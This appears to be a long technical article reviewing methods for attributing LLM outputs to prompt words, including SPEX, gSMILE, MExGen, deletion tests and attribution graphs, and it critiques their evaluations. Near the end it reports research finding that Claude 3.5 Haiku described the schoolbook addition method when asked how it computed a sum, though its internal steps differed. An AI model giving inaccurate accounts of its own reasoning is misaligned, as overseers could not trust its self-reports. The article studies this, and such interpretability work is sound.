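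The larger problem is the number of trials, which for SPEX ranged from 16,128 to 43,008 per text in these tests, depending on length. At two seconds each, the time Dehghani and colleagues measured for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 30,000 trials would take about 17 hours if run one after another. For shorter texts, a simpler option is an ordinary regression with a term for every pair, which had an $R^2$ of 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words (SPEX had 0.93) and 0.59 on HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences (SPEX had 0.57).

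### The trolley problem

Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Pulling the lever achieves nothing and might strain a muscle. The correct response was to agree that one should not pull it, but the model disagreed 92.1% of the time.

According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" did the most to cause the mistake. SPEX found a large interaction between four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the mistake.

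This is better evidence than an $R^2$ because it tests a specific prediction on the model itself and keeps the prompt grammatical. It would be more convincing if they had also reported replacing only "pulling" and "lever", since those two words might have been enough. The test also uses a single prompt and an old model.

### ProxySPEX: finding interactions with trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of trials by using another regularity. When a set of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions, removing one word from one of the largest interactions left a set that was also among the largest more than 80% of the time, on average.

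ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the output by asking a series of yes/no questions, such as "Is 'not' present?" and then "Is 'good' present?", so each path through the tree describes a combination of words. Boosting adds many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. (Butler and colleagues call the trees a proxy model, but they play the part of a surrogate.)

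The software then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, working up from the ends of the branches. At each question, it takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches. In the "not good" tree, the average rating is 0.5 on the branch without "not" and −0.5 on the branch with it. Half the difference is $(0.5-(-0.5))/2=0.5$, the coefficient for "not" found above. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve the fit on the reviews and the captions.

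Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a linear Lasso surrogate on 20 film reviews and 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned images. They ran between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ trials, where $n$ is the number of parts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 trials for 100 parts. ProxySPEX's fit was 15% to 25% better than Lasso's on average. Lasso stopped improving as they added trials, but ProxySPEX kept improving. Removing the parts that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output over 20% more than removing those that Lasso ranked highest. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX with about a tenth of the trials.

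These results cover only 170 examples and small models. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion. The trees also did poorly on artificial data in which groups of five words had an effect together but no smaller subset of them did. Trees are built one question at a time, so a combination is hard to find if none of its words matters alone.

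### Can anyone read the result?

A heat map gives each word one colour, so it can't show a score for a pair of words. Both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than scores for single words. The user gets a list of perhaps 100 or 200 sets of words, each with a number.

A surrogate that includes interactions can need fewer coefficients than a linear one with a coefficient for every word. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX used about 82 coefficients on average and still fitted better than LIME. But Fourier coefficients are hard to read. The −0.5 for "not" and "good" lowers the rating by 0.5 when both words or neither are present, and raises it by 0.5 when only one is. The earlier form, $g-2ng$, is much clearer because "good" adds 1 and having both words subtracts 2. Software can convert either form into the other exactly.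 Kang and colleagues fit the Fourier form because it amplifies noise less, and convert it afterwards.

Converting the interactions back into Shapley values restores the heat map but leaves "good" blank again. A better compromise is to show the ordinary heat map and list the three or four largest interactions underneath. The list is probably unnecessary if the linear surrogate fits well on held-out masks, but the colours alone may mislead if it fits badly.

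A user who already suspects a particular pair doesn't need SPEX. Marichal and Mathonet describe a measure of interaction that goes back to Guillermo Owen, and it takes only three altered prompts: one without the first word, one without the second and one without both. The interaction is

$$v(\text{full})-v(\text{without first})-v(\text{without second})+v(\text{without both}).$$

For "not good", this is $-1-1-0+0=-2$, the same as the coefficient of $ng$. A result near zero means that the two effects add up, at least with the rest of the prompt in place. If the model samples its answers at random, each of the four prompts needs several runs.

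## How can we tell whether the scores are true to the model?

In the bank's case, two calls to the model would show which explanation is faithful, one without "stolen" and one without "regards". Longer prompts and answers need more systematic tests, and researchers mainly use four:

- Surrogate fit is how well the surrogate predicts the measured changes in the answer.
- Repeatability is how similar the scores are when someone runs the method again on the same prompt.
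- Stability is how similar the scores are after a small edit that should not matter.
- A deletion curve shows how much the answer changes as someone removes the highest-scored parts of the prompt.

Only the deletion curve directly tests whether the highlighted words influence the answer. Dehghani and colleagues report the other three measures for gSMILE, plus one of their own that they call faithfulness.

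### How well does gSMILE's surrogate fit?

The table gives the weighted $R^2$ of gSMILE's surrogate on "What is the meaning of life?".

| Altered prompts | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

(A separate comparison in the paper gives 0.70 for Claude 2.1 with 32 prompts.)

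The fit looks good at 32 prompts and poor at 256. An $R^2$ of 0.24 means the surrogate's squared errors are 76% as large as they would be if it always predicted the average distance.

Part of the fall in $R^2$ occurs because small samples inflate it. If the distances were pure noise, a surrogate with six words would still have an average $R^2$ of about 0.19 on 32 rows, but only 0.02 on 256. Adjusted $R^2$ corrects for this and still falls, from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5, from 0.64 to 0.22 for Llama and from 0.65 to 0.25 for Claude.

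Dehghani and colleagues suggest that more prompts improve the local fit but may dilute the overall pattern. This is doubtful for a six-word prompt, because 256 trials probably cover nearly all of its 64 masks. The results from 256 trials are therefore the best guide to how well a linear surrogate describes these models on this prompt, and the higher figures from 32 trials are probably inflated.

Something else seems to have changed between the runs. The squared errors fell as the number of prompts grew, for example from 0.039 to 0.012 for GPT-3.5. $R^2$ compares these errors with the spread of the measured distances, so it could only have fallen as well if the spread shrank even faster. By my reading of the formulas, that would be odd for any sample of the same 64 masks. The published figures imply that the spread shrank by a factor of at least five on all three models. A change in how the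 software scaled the distances could explain this.

A low $R^2$ can mean that the words interact or that the model's answers are noisy. Trials that repeat the same mask can show which. If the answers to the same altered prompt vary widely, the problem is noise. If they barely vary and the surrogate still predicts them badly, the problem is interactions. With 256 trials, each mask appears about four times on average, which would be enough for a rough check.

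A high $R^2$ can also mislead, because it shows only that the surrogate predicts its target. Suppose a chatbot repeats the user's question before answering it, and the output distance counts changed words. Removing a word from the prompt then also removes it from the output, so a linear surrogate fits almost perfectly and gives every word about the same score. These scores would reflect the repetition without showing what determined the actual answer.

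### Fits to different targets

Dehghani and colleagues chose Word Mover's Distance (WMD) for both prompts and answers because this combination gave the highest $R^2$. They compared it with cosine distance on GPT-3.5, using about 30 altered prompts:

| Distance between prompts | Distance between answers | Weighted $R^2$ | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.32 | 0.017 |
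| Cosine | WMD | 0.42 | 0.022 |
| WMD | Cosine | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| WMD | WMD | 0.71 | 0.039 |

Changing how the distance between answers is measured changes what the surrogate has to predict. If $R^2$ is 0.71 with one measure and 0.40 with another, the first target was easier to predict with a linear function, but the first set of scores isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

We can't tell from the squared errors either. Using WMD for both distances gives the largest error in the table, but the two output distances may have different scales, so the errors may not be comparable.

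Rows that share an output distance are easier to compare. With WMD between the answers, switching the distance between prompts from cosine to WMD raises $R^2$ from 0.42 to 0.71. This is the best evidence here for gSMILE's choice, but it is imperfect because the distance between prompts sets the weights, so changing it also changes which errors count most.

There is also a sign that the runs used different data. Dehghani and colleagues repeated the comparison with Bayesian ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. With WMD for both distances, its weighted squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.039 for ordinary weighted regression. But ordinary weighted regression minimises the weighted squared error, so no other linear surrogate can have a lower error on the data used for fitting. Either the two runs differed in their altered prompts, answers or weights, or the errors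 were measured on prompts that were not used for fitting.

Their conclusion that gSMILE fits better than LIME depends on this comparison. A fairer test would use the same answers and the same output distance for every method, and measure each method's errors on masks that were not used to fit it.

### Running it again

To test repeatability, Dehghani and colleagues ran gSMILE ten times on "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 altered prompts each time. The standard deviation of a word's score across the runs was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1.

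Whether 0.066 is a problem depends on how far apart the scores are. If two words have true scores that differ by 0.05, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single Llama run would put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. The figure is about 14% for Claude and practically zero for GPT-3.5. With a difference of 0.20, like the one between "capital" and "France" in the earlier example, a single run on any of the three models would nearly always put the words in the right order.

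This is useful to know before comparing two shades of red in a heat map. But the result comes from a single prompt, and the low figure for GPT-3.5 may be due more to how randomly the model sampled its answers than to gSMILE.

We can trust a single run only if the scores are repeatable, but repeatability is weak evidence that they are faithful to the model. A method that scored words by their length, for example, would give the same scores every time without ever running the model.

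### Adding a token that should not matter

To test stability, Dehghani and colleagues added a token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the important words before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the important words change from "meaning" and "life" to "meaning" and "is", one word is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the index is 1/3.

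The average index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.44 means that about 61% of the important words stayed important.

That isn't far above chance for short prompts. An explanation that picked three of six words at random each time would have an average index of about 0.37, and one that picked two of six would average 0.24. So the figures for Llama and Claude are only mildly reassuring, and a random baseline would make them easier to interpret.

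They also need a baseline from the unchanged prompt. The highlighted words may have changed because of the added token, or because gSMILE gives somewhat different scores on every run. Running the original prompt twice and computing the same index would show how much of the instability comes from this variation between runs.

A change in the explanation isn't always a fault, because if the added token made the model rely on different words, a faithful explanation should change too. The word-length method, by contrast, would pass this test almost perfectly, since adding a token doesn't alter the lengths of the other words. It would help to report the size of the change in the model's answer alongside the Jaccard index, because an explanation that changes while the answer stays the same is more suspicious.

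Dehghani and colleagues also conclude that gSMILE is more stable than LIME, citing the stability results. But those results cover only gSMILE, on three models, so they can't support a comparison with LIME or any other method. They can only show differences between the models, such as gSMILE being more stable on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2.1.

### A correlation of 0.994

Dehghani and colleagues define faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg do, but they measure it by checking whether models with higher published benchmark accuracy also have attribution scores that better match a list of important keywords. They quantify the match with AUROC, the chance that a keyword scores higher than a word not on the list.

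| Model | Published accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 68.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.88 |

The correlation between AUROC and accuracy is 0.994, but it is based on only three models. Its two-sided p-value is about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two of the models have the same AUROC and nearly the same accuracy, so the correlation mostly reflects Claude 2.1 being higher on both. The correlations for two other measures of keyword agreement were about 0.80, with p-values of about 0.4.

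Adding more models would not fix the measure, because it compares models with each other and doesn't test faithfulness, which is about whether particular words influenced a particular answer. We can't tell from Claude 2.1's benchmark accuracy whether deleting "stolen" would change its answer to Tom. If a capable model did rely on "regards", a faithful explanation would lower its keyword agreement and so weaken the correlation.

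Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the measure could serve as a proxy for a model's reliability. This separate claim would be interesting if it held across dozens of models, but three are far too few to support it.

### Deletion curves

To plot a deletion curve, the evaluator removes the highest-ranked part of the prompt, then the top two, then the top three, and records how much the answer changes each time. If the ranking is good, the change grows quickly.

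In "capital France please", the surrogate ranks "France" first, "capital" second and "please" third. Removing the words one at a time in that order moves the answer by a total of 0.60, then 0.80, then 0.85. A bad ranking that starts with "please" and then "capital" gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.85. Both rankings end at 0.85 because the whole prompt has been removed by then, so only the earlier steps separate good rankings from bad ones. The average over the first two steps is 0.70 for the good ranking and 0.25 for the bad one.

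Monteiro Paes and colleagues published an expanded version of their deletion tests in 2025. They used 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets for DistilBART, 500 for each of the larger models, and 1,000 questions from SQuAD. The table gives the area under the curve for the first 20% of tokens removed, and higher values are better.

| Texts | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
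|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM news | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM news | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail news | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD questions | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
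| SQuAD questions | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

L-SHAP is a version of the Shapley value that takes less computation because it removes only a part and its near neighbours. PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP library, gives one score to each span of tokens. The three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight comparisons, even though PartitionSHAP had at least as many calls to the model. Part of their advantage may come from scoring sentences, phrases and words, whereas PartitionSHAP scored arbitrary spans.

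The differences among the MExGen methods are much smaller. C-LIME leads leave-one-out by at most about 4%, and the two tie in one row. In the earlier version of the paper, C-LIME led by 12% to 16% when only the output text was available, but in the later version it leads by at most 3% in those cases. (For the larger models, both methods used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split, which limited how much they could differ.) The case for running extra trials is therefore weaker than it first appeared, at least if the user only wants a ranking.

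### What deletion can miss

Deletion curves come closest to testing faithfulness, but they depend only on how the scores rank the parts of the prompt, so doubling the score of "France" would not change the curve. They also don't solve the problem of damaged prompts.

Deletion tests can also underrate an explanation of a repetitive text. If a leaflet gives the same warning twice, and a ranking puts one copy first and the other tenth, the curve could stay flat for nine steps because the second copy is still in the prompt, even though the first sentence deleted was important.

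The test also resembles the methods it evaluates. The first step of the curve measures the effect of removing a single part, as leave-one-out does. If all the parts are the same length and the test uses the same scalarizer, no ranking can beat leave-one-out at this step. This overlap is fair if the user wants to know the effects of deletion, but the test gives little assurance about the effects of replacing a word or rewriting a sentence. SPEX's trolley example is a more independent check, because it used synonyms to test an interaction found by removing words.

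The choice of scalarizer matters less than one might expect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that C-LIME could beat PartitionSHAP even when the test used a different scalarizer from the one used to compute C-LIME's scores.

gSMILE's published evaluation has no deletion curve, though one would be easy to add. For a six-word question, it would take at most six more calls to the model.

### Asking the model instead

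A language model can also rank the parts of its own prompt, which takes only one more call. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this by having two models summarise news articles. They then showed each model its summary and the article, divided into numbered units, and asked which units had been most important for producing the summary. The same deletion test compared the model's list with MExGen's scores:

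| Texts | Model | Measure | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | log probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | log probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
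| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME won every comparison, and its area was about double or more when the measure was log probability. MExGen had some advantage because it used the same measure for its scores and for the test, which the model could not do. The larger model, DeepSeek-V3, came close on CNN/Daily Mail, where its own ranking tied with leave-one-out.

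So altering the prompt seems to be more faithful than asking the model, but the gap may depend a lot on the model. DeepSeek-V3 was powerful at the time of the test and is now well behind the best models, so the gap may have grown or shrunk since.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

A comparison of two methods can also go wrong if the test removes more text for one than for the other. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC.

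Soft-NS and Soft-NC scale each word's score to lie between 0 and 1, then use it as a probability. In Soft-NS it is the probability of keeping the word, so a word with a score of 0.9 usually stays. In Soft-NC it is the probability of removing the word. If the scores are good, the words left by Soft-NS should preserve the model's prediction, and the removals in Soft-NC should change it a lot. Both measures remove a word by setting its embedding to zero, so the sentence keeps its length.

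They measure the change in the next-token probabilities with the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_v\left(\sqrt{P(v)}-\sqrt{Q(v)}\right)^2},$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. If $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

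A method with higher scores overall keeps more words under Soft-NS, so it preserves the prediction better even if it ranks the words badly. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132 and no established method in the comparison exceeded 0.089, so the test clearly isn't measuring faithfulness.

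Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. Raising the scores to the power $\alpha$ never changes the order of the words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26, so the first has an advantage under Soft-NS. With a target of $\pi=0.6$, the first method's scores already have the right average, and $\alpha=0.5$ makes the second method's scores identical to them. The two methods then get the same result, which seems right because they rank the words in the same order and differ only in the size of their scores.

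They repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. Deletion curves that compare methods at the same percentage of tokens removed, such as MExGen's, already have this kind of control.

### Random scores are hard to beat

Huang and Chan used the corrected measures on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to compare attention weights, several gradient-based methods and two methods that alter the input. They also ran most of the comparison on Llama 3.1 70B. With the amount of retained text controlled, random scores had the worst average Soft-NS on all three models, as they should.

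The corrected Soft-NC results are more troubling, because random scores on average did at least as well as three of the established methods on each of the three models. Random scores also did surprisingly well in TokenSHAP's random-word test, and together these results are a good argument for including them in every comparison. Even under Soft-NS, most methods clearly beat random scores only when the test kept at least half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

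In the paper that introduces Grad-ELLM, a gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on all three models. But the number of model layers it uses was chosen separately for each dataset and model, according to which setting did best on these same measures. On one of the two smaller models, its lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores 0.55, while plain attention weights and Value Zeroing both score 0.57.

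The ranking of methods also changes with the test. In ordinary deletion tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Value Zeroing did best. In insertion tests, which add the top-ranked words back to an empty input, the gradient-based method DeepLIFT did best, and the standard version of Grad-ELLM beat only ReAGent and random scores. Anyone who calls one method "more faithful" than another therefore needs to say which test they mean.

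Huang and Chan did not test LIME or any similar surrogate, so their results are not direct evidence about gSMILE or MExGen. Their measures need the model's embeddings and probabilities, so they can't be used on closed models. The models they tested, like those in the gSMILE and MExGen tests, are well behind today's best.

Someone with only API access can apply the same principle to a single prompt by deleting the three highest-scored words and measuring how much the answer changes, then doing the same for several random sets of three words. If deleting the top three doesn't clearly change the answer more than deleting the random sets does, there is little reason to trust the heat map.

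## What do the scores reveal about a prompt, and do they show the model's reasoning?

If a heat map passes a deletion test, the words it highlights affect the model's output. Dehghani and colleagues draw larger conclusions from gSMILE's heat maps, using them to look for gender bias, explain why some instructions work well and trace how a model reasons. They use only a handful of prompts for each.

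### "Meaning" and "life"

For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", gSMILE consistently highlighted "meaning" and "life" on all three models. These are the prompt's only content words, so a program that highlighted nouns without running a model would have chosen the same two. The result suggests that gSMILE isn't badly broken, but it reveals little about the models.

It doesn't even show that the models respond to the sense of "meaning", because deleting the word also garbles the question. Replacing the word would be a better test. If changing it to "purpose" hardly affects the answer but changing it to "price" affects it a lot, the sense of the word matters.

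Dehghani and colleagues also compared attention weights from a model's final layer across ten phrasings of the question, including commands such as "Please give me the meaning of life". "Life" tended to get the most weight in the commands, while "meaning" often got as much or more in the questions. Unlike gSMILE scores, these weights measure how heavily the model draws on one token when it processes another, which may differ from the first token's influence on the answer. Reading them also requires access to the model's internals, which gSMILE is meant to work without.

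### Men's and women's perspectives

Dehghani and colleagues then added "from men's perspective" or "from women's perspective" to the question. On GPT-3.5, "women" tended to score higher than "men". The two scores were more even on Claude 3.5 (most of the paper uses Claude 2.1) and varied more on Llama 3.1. The researchers conclude that gSMILE exposes "fairness-related sensitivities", and they advise leaving gendered modifiers out of prompts.

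A user who asks for women's perspective wants the word "women" to affect the answer. A high score for that word may just mean that the model followed the instruction, and a score of zero would be more worrying.

The difference between the two words' scores is harder to interpret. It may reflect a real bias, if GPT-3.5's default answer is closer to the one it gives about men. But the scores come from two separate prompts, each with its own original answer, and one of those answers may have been longer or more unusual. Equal scores would not rule out bias either, since a thoughtful answer and an insulting one can be equally far from the default.

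Some of the variation may be noise. In the repeatability test on the neutral question, a word's score had a standard deviation of 0.066 for Llama. If this also holds here, the difference between two words with the same true score has a standard deviation of about 0.09. GPT-3.5's scores hardly varied between runs, so a visible gap between two words on that model is probably repeatable, whatever its cause.

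An easy first check would be to run the same comparison with "farmers'" and "sailors'". If those scores differ as much as the scores for "men's" and "women's", the gap is not evidence of an effect specific to gender.

A claim about bias also requires a task in which gender should not matter, and a measure of the model's decisions instead of the distance between texts. For example, in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate. They changed only the name on the résumé, which was stereotypically male or female and stereotypically Black or White, and ran each prompt 100 times. Because the rest of the résumé stayed the same, a difference in the interview rate that is too large to be chance is evidence of bias. The test would need many different résumés to show how common the bias is.

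### Two instructions for arithmetic

Dehghani and colleagues also analysed two instructions from OPRO, Google's prompt-search method. One tells GPT-3.5 that "a small quantity of arithmetic and a logical approach" will help to solve the problem. Using 1,024 altered prompts, gSMILE scored "arithmetic", "approach" and "solution" highest. The instruction as printed contains "solve" but not "solution", so either gSMILE scored a different wording or the list of words has a mistake. The other asks GPT-4 to combine "numerical command and clear thinking", and the top words were "numerical", "command" and "answer".

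Dehghani and colleagues infer that effective prompts amplify the terms that carry the meaning, which makes reasoning more reliable. These instructions are valuable because they raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but gSMILE measured how much the answer's text changed. A word can change how a model explains its solution without changing whether the solution is right. The paper also doesn't mention attaching a problem to either instruction. Without one, a model might well ask for the problem, and the scores would then explain that request.

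To find out which words raise accuracy, someone could attach the instruction to 1,000 problems, delete one word at a time and count the correct answers. For a 16-word instruction, this takes 17,000 calls, including 1,000 for the full version. But if accuracy is about 80%, the difference between two independent runs of 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a word that raises accuracy by one or two points.

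Testing the claim about effective prompts also requires scoring ineffective ones. If "arithmetic" and "approach" score just as highly in an instruction that doesn't help, their scores can't explain why this instruction helps.

### Multiple-choice questions

Dehghani and colleagues made heat maps for selected questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. They say the model was GPT-3.5, but it is listed as GPT-4 in the caption of the corresponding figure in Dehghani's thesis.

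In their view, heat maps that consistently highlight key subject terms suggest stable reasoning, but the same heat maps could appear if the model remembers the question from its training data or picks the option that sounds most familiar. With any of these methods, it is hard to answer a question about enzymes if the word "enzyme" is missing.

A better study would choose the questions at random and include some that the model gets wrong. If the heat maps look the same for right and wrong answers, they can't be used to judge the quality of the reasoning. Shuffling the four options would also help, since a model that relies on the content should choose the same option wherever it appears.

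### What an attribution graph traces

The boldest claim is that gSMILE produces "structured reasoning paths" as well as heat maps. Dehghani and colleagues compare one example with an attribution graph, a diagram of a model's internal steps developed at Anthropic, and write that gSMILE's interpretability "matches or surpasses industry standards". They report no measurement that supports this. In their caption, they describe Anthropic's image as the reasoning path and gSMILE's as token-level importance, and the thesis calls gSMILE's image a heat map. The regression provides no basis for a reasoning path because it returns only one number per word, with no information about the steps between the words and the answer.

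An attribution graph does represent steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one by training a second network to imitate part of the language model. The second network is made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The graph for a prompt links the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. It also has error nodes for whatever the imitation fails to capture. The arrow from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

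$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can follow the contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with those for "capital" to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favour "Austin" directly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

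gSMILE could give high scores to "capital" and "Dallas", but it could never give a score to "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt.

Attribution graphs also have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. In tests on a small 18-layer model that left out the easiest tokens, the best imitation predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. When Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for a prompt, they add corrections that make the imitation's outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt. The imitation may still reach those outputs by different steps, so they check their graphs by intervening in the original model.

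The original method's graphs also leave out part of the computation, because they show what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moves it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this.

Deleting a word avoids this particular gap. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, which the model completed. In the graph, "National" had almost no influence, which they suspect is because it acts through the part that the method leaves out. Deleting "National" and running the model again would measure its combined influence through all routes, but wouldn't separate them.

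Dehghani and colleagues argue that only people with privileged access can use methods like Anthropic's. This is still true for closed models, but no longer for models with public weights, because Anthropic has released an open-source library for finding circuits.

### Two procedures with the same scores

A word's score shows that the word mattered, but not what steps the model took, because different steps can lead to the same outputs. For example, there are several ways to add 36 and 59, and they all give 95.

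One program adds 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A second program estimates that the total is near 92 and, in parallel, looks up that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, then combines the two results to get 95. If both programs treat a missing number as zero, each returns 95 for the full prompt, 36 or 59 if one number is missing, and 0 if both are.

Any method that only compares outputs will give the two programs identical scores. If the output is the total, the scores are 36 for the first number and 59 for the second. A linear surrogate fits both programs perfectly ($R^2 = 1$), and leave-one-out gives the same scores. These scores are as faithful as word scores can be, but they don't show whether the program carried a 1.

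The second program is a simplified version of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, so asking it was no substitute for examining its internal computation.

They tested the path for the last digit by changing it directly. In a list of academic citations, the model used the same "6 plus 9" feature to predict that volume 36 of a journal had appeared in 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. gSMILE has no equivalent experiment because it changes only the prompt, which stayed the same here.

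### When the model writes its reasoning first

Dehghani and colleagues did not test gSMILE on any reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In these models, a word in the prompt can influence the answer directly or through the chain of thought, which becomes part of the model's input as it writes.

Suppose the bank switches to a reasoning model that does rely on "stolen". The model writes, "The customer's card was stolen, so this can't wait," and answers "urgent". To score "stolen", the bank deletes it from the message, then either keeps the original reasoning or has the model write new reasoning from the altered message. The table gives invented probabilities of "urgent" for each combination of message and reasoning.

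| Message | Original reasoning | Reasoning written without "stolen" in the message |
|---|---|---|
| With "stolen" | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Without "stolen" | 0.95 | 0.30 |

If the bank keeps the original reasoning, deleting "stolen" lowers the probability by only 0.03, because the reasoning still mentions the theft. If the model generates new reasoning, the probability falls by 0.68. The first figure measures the word's direct influence and the second its total influence. Either can be the right one to report, but a heat map based on the first would barely highlight "stolen".

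Changing the reasoning lowers the probability by 0.65 when "stolen" is missing from the message, but by only 0.38 when it is present, so the rest of the total isn't a fixed amount of "influence through the reasoning". The word and the reasoning interact, as "capital" and "France" do, except that here the model wrote the reasoning itself.

It is easy to choose between direct and total influence by accident. MExGen's log-probability formula measures only direct influence if the software keeps the reasoning fixed and scores the final answer. gSMILE has the model rewrite the whole output, so it measures total influence. But if the output includes the reasoning, which may be hundreds of words long, rephrasing that reasoning could change the text more than switching the answer from "urgent" to "routine". Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem when the goal is to explain the decision.

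### Resampling one sentence of the reasoning

Researchers can also perturb the sentences of the model's reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

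They measured the importance of a sentence $S_i$ as follows:

1. Keep everything before $S_i$ and have the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence, $T_i$.
2. Keep only the continuations in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, according to their embeddings.
3. Have the model continue 100 times with $S_i$ in place.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups with a KL divergence:

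$$\text{importance}(S_i)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big).$$

Here $A'$ is the final answer after a different sentence and $A$ is the final answer after $S_i$. If the model is right 40% of the time with a different sentence and 90% of the time with $S_i$, and only one wrong answer is possible, the importance is about 0.75.

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Calculations were the most important sentences under the older method, but under resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

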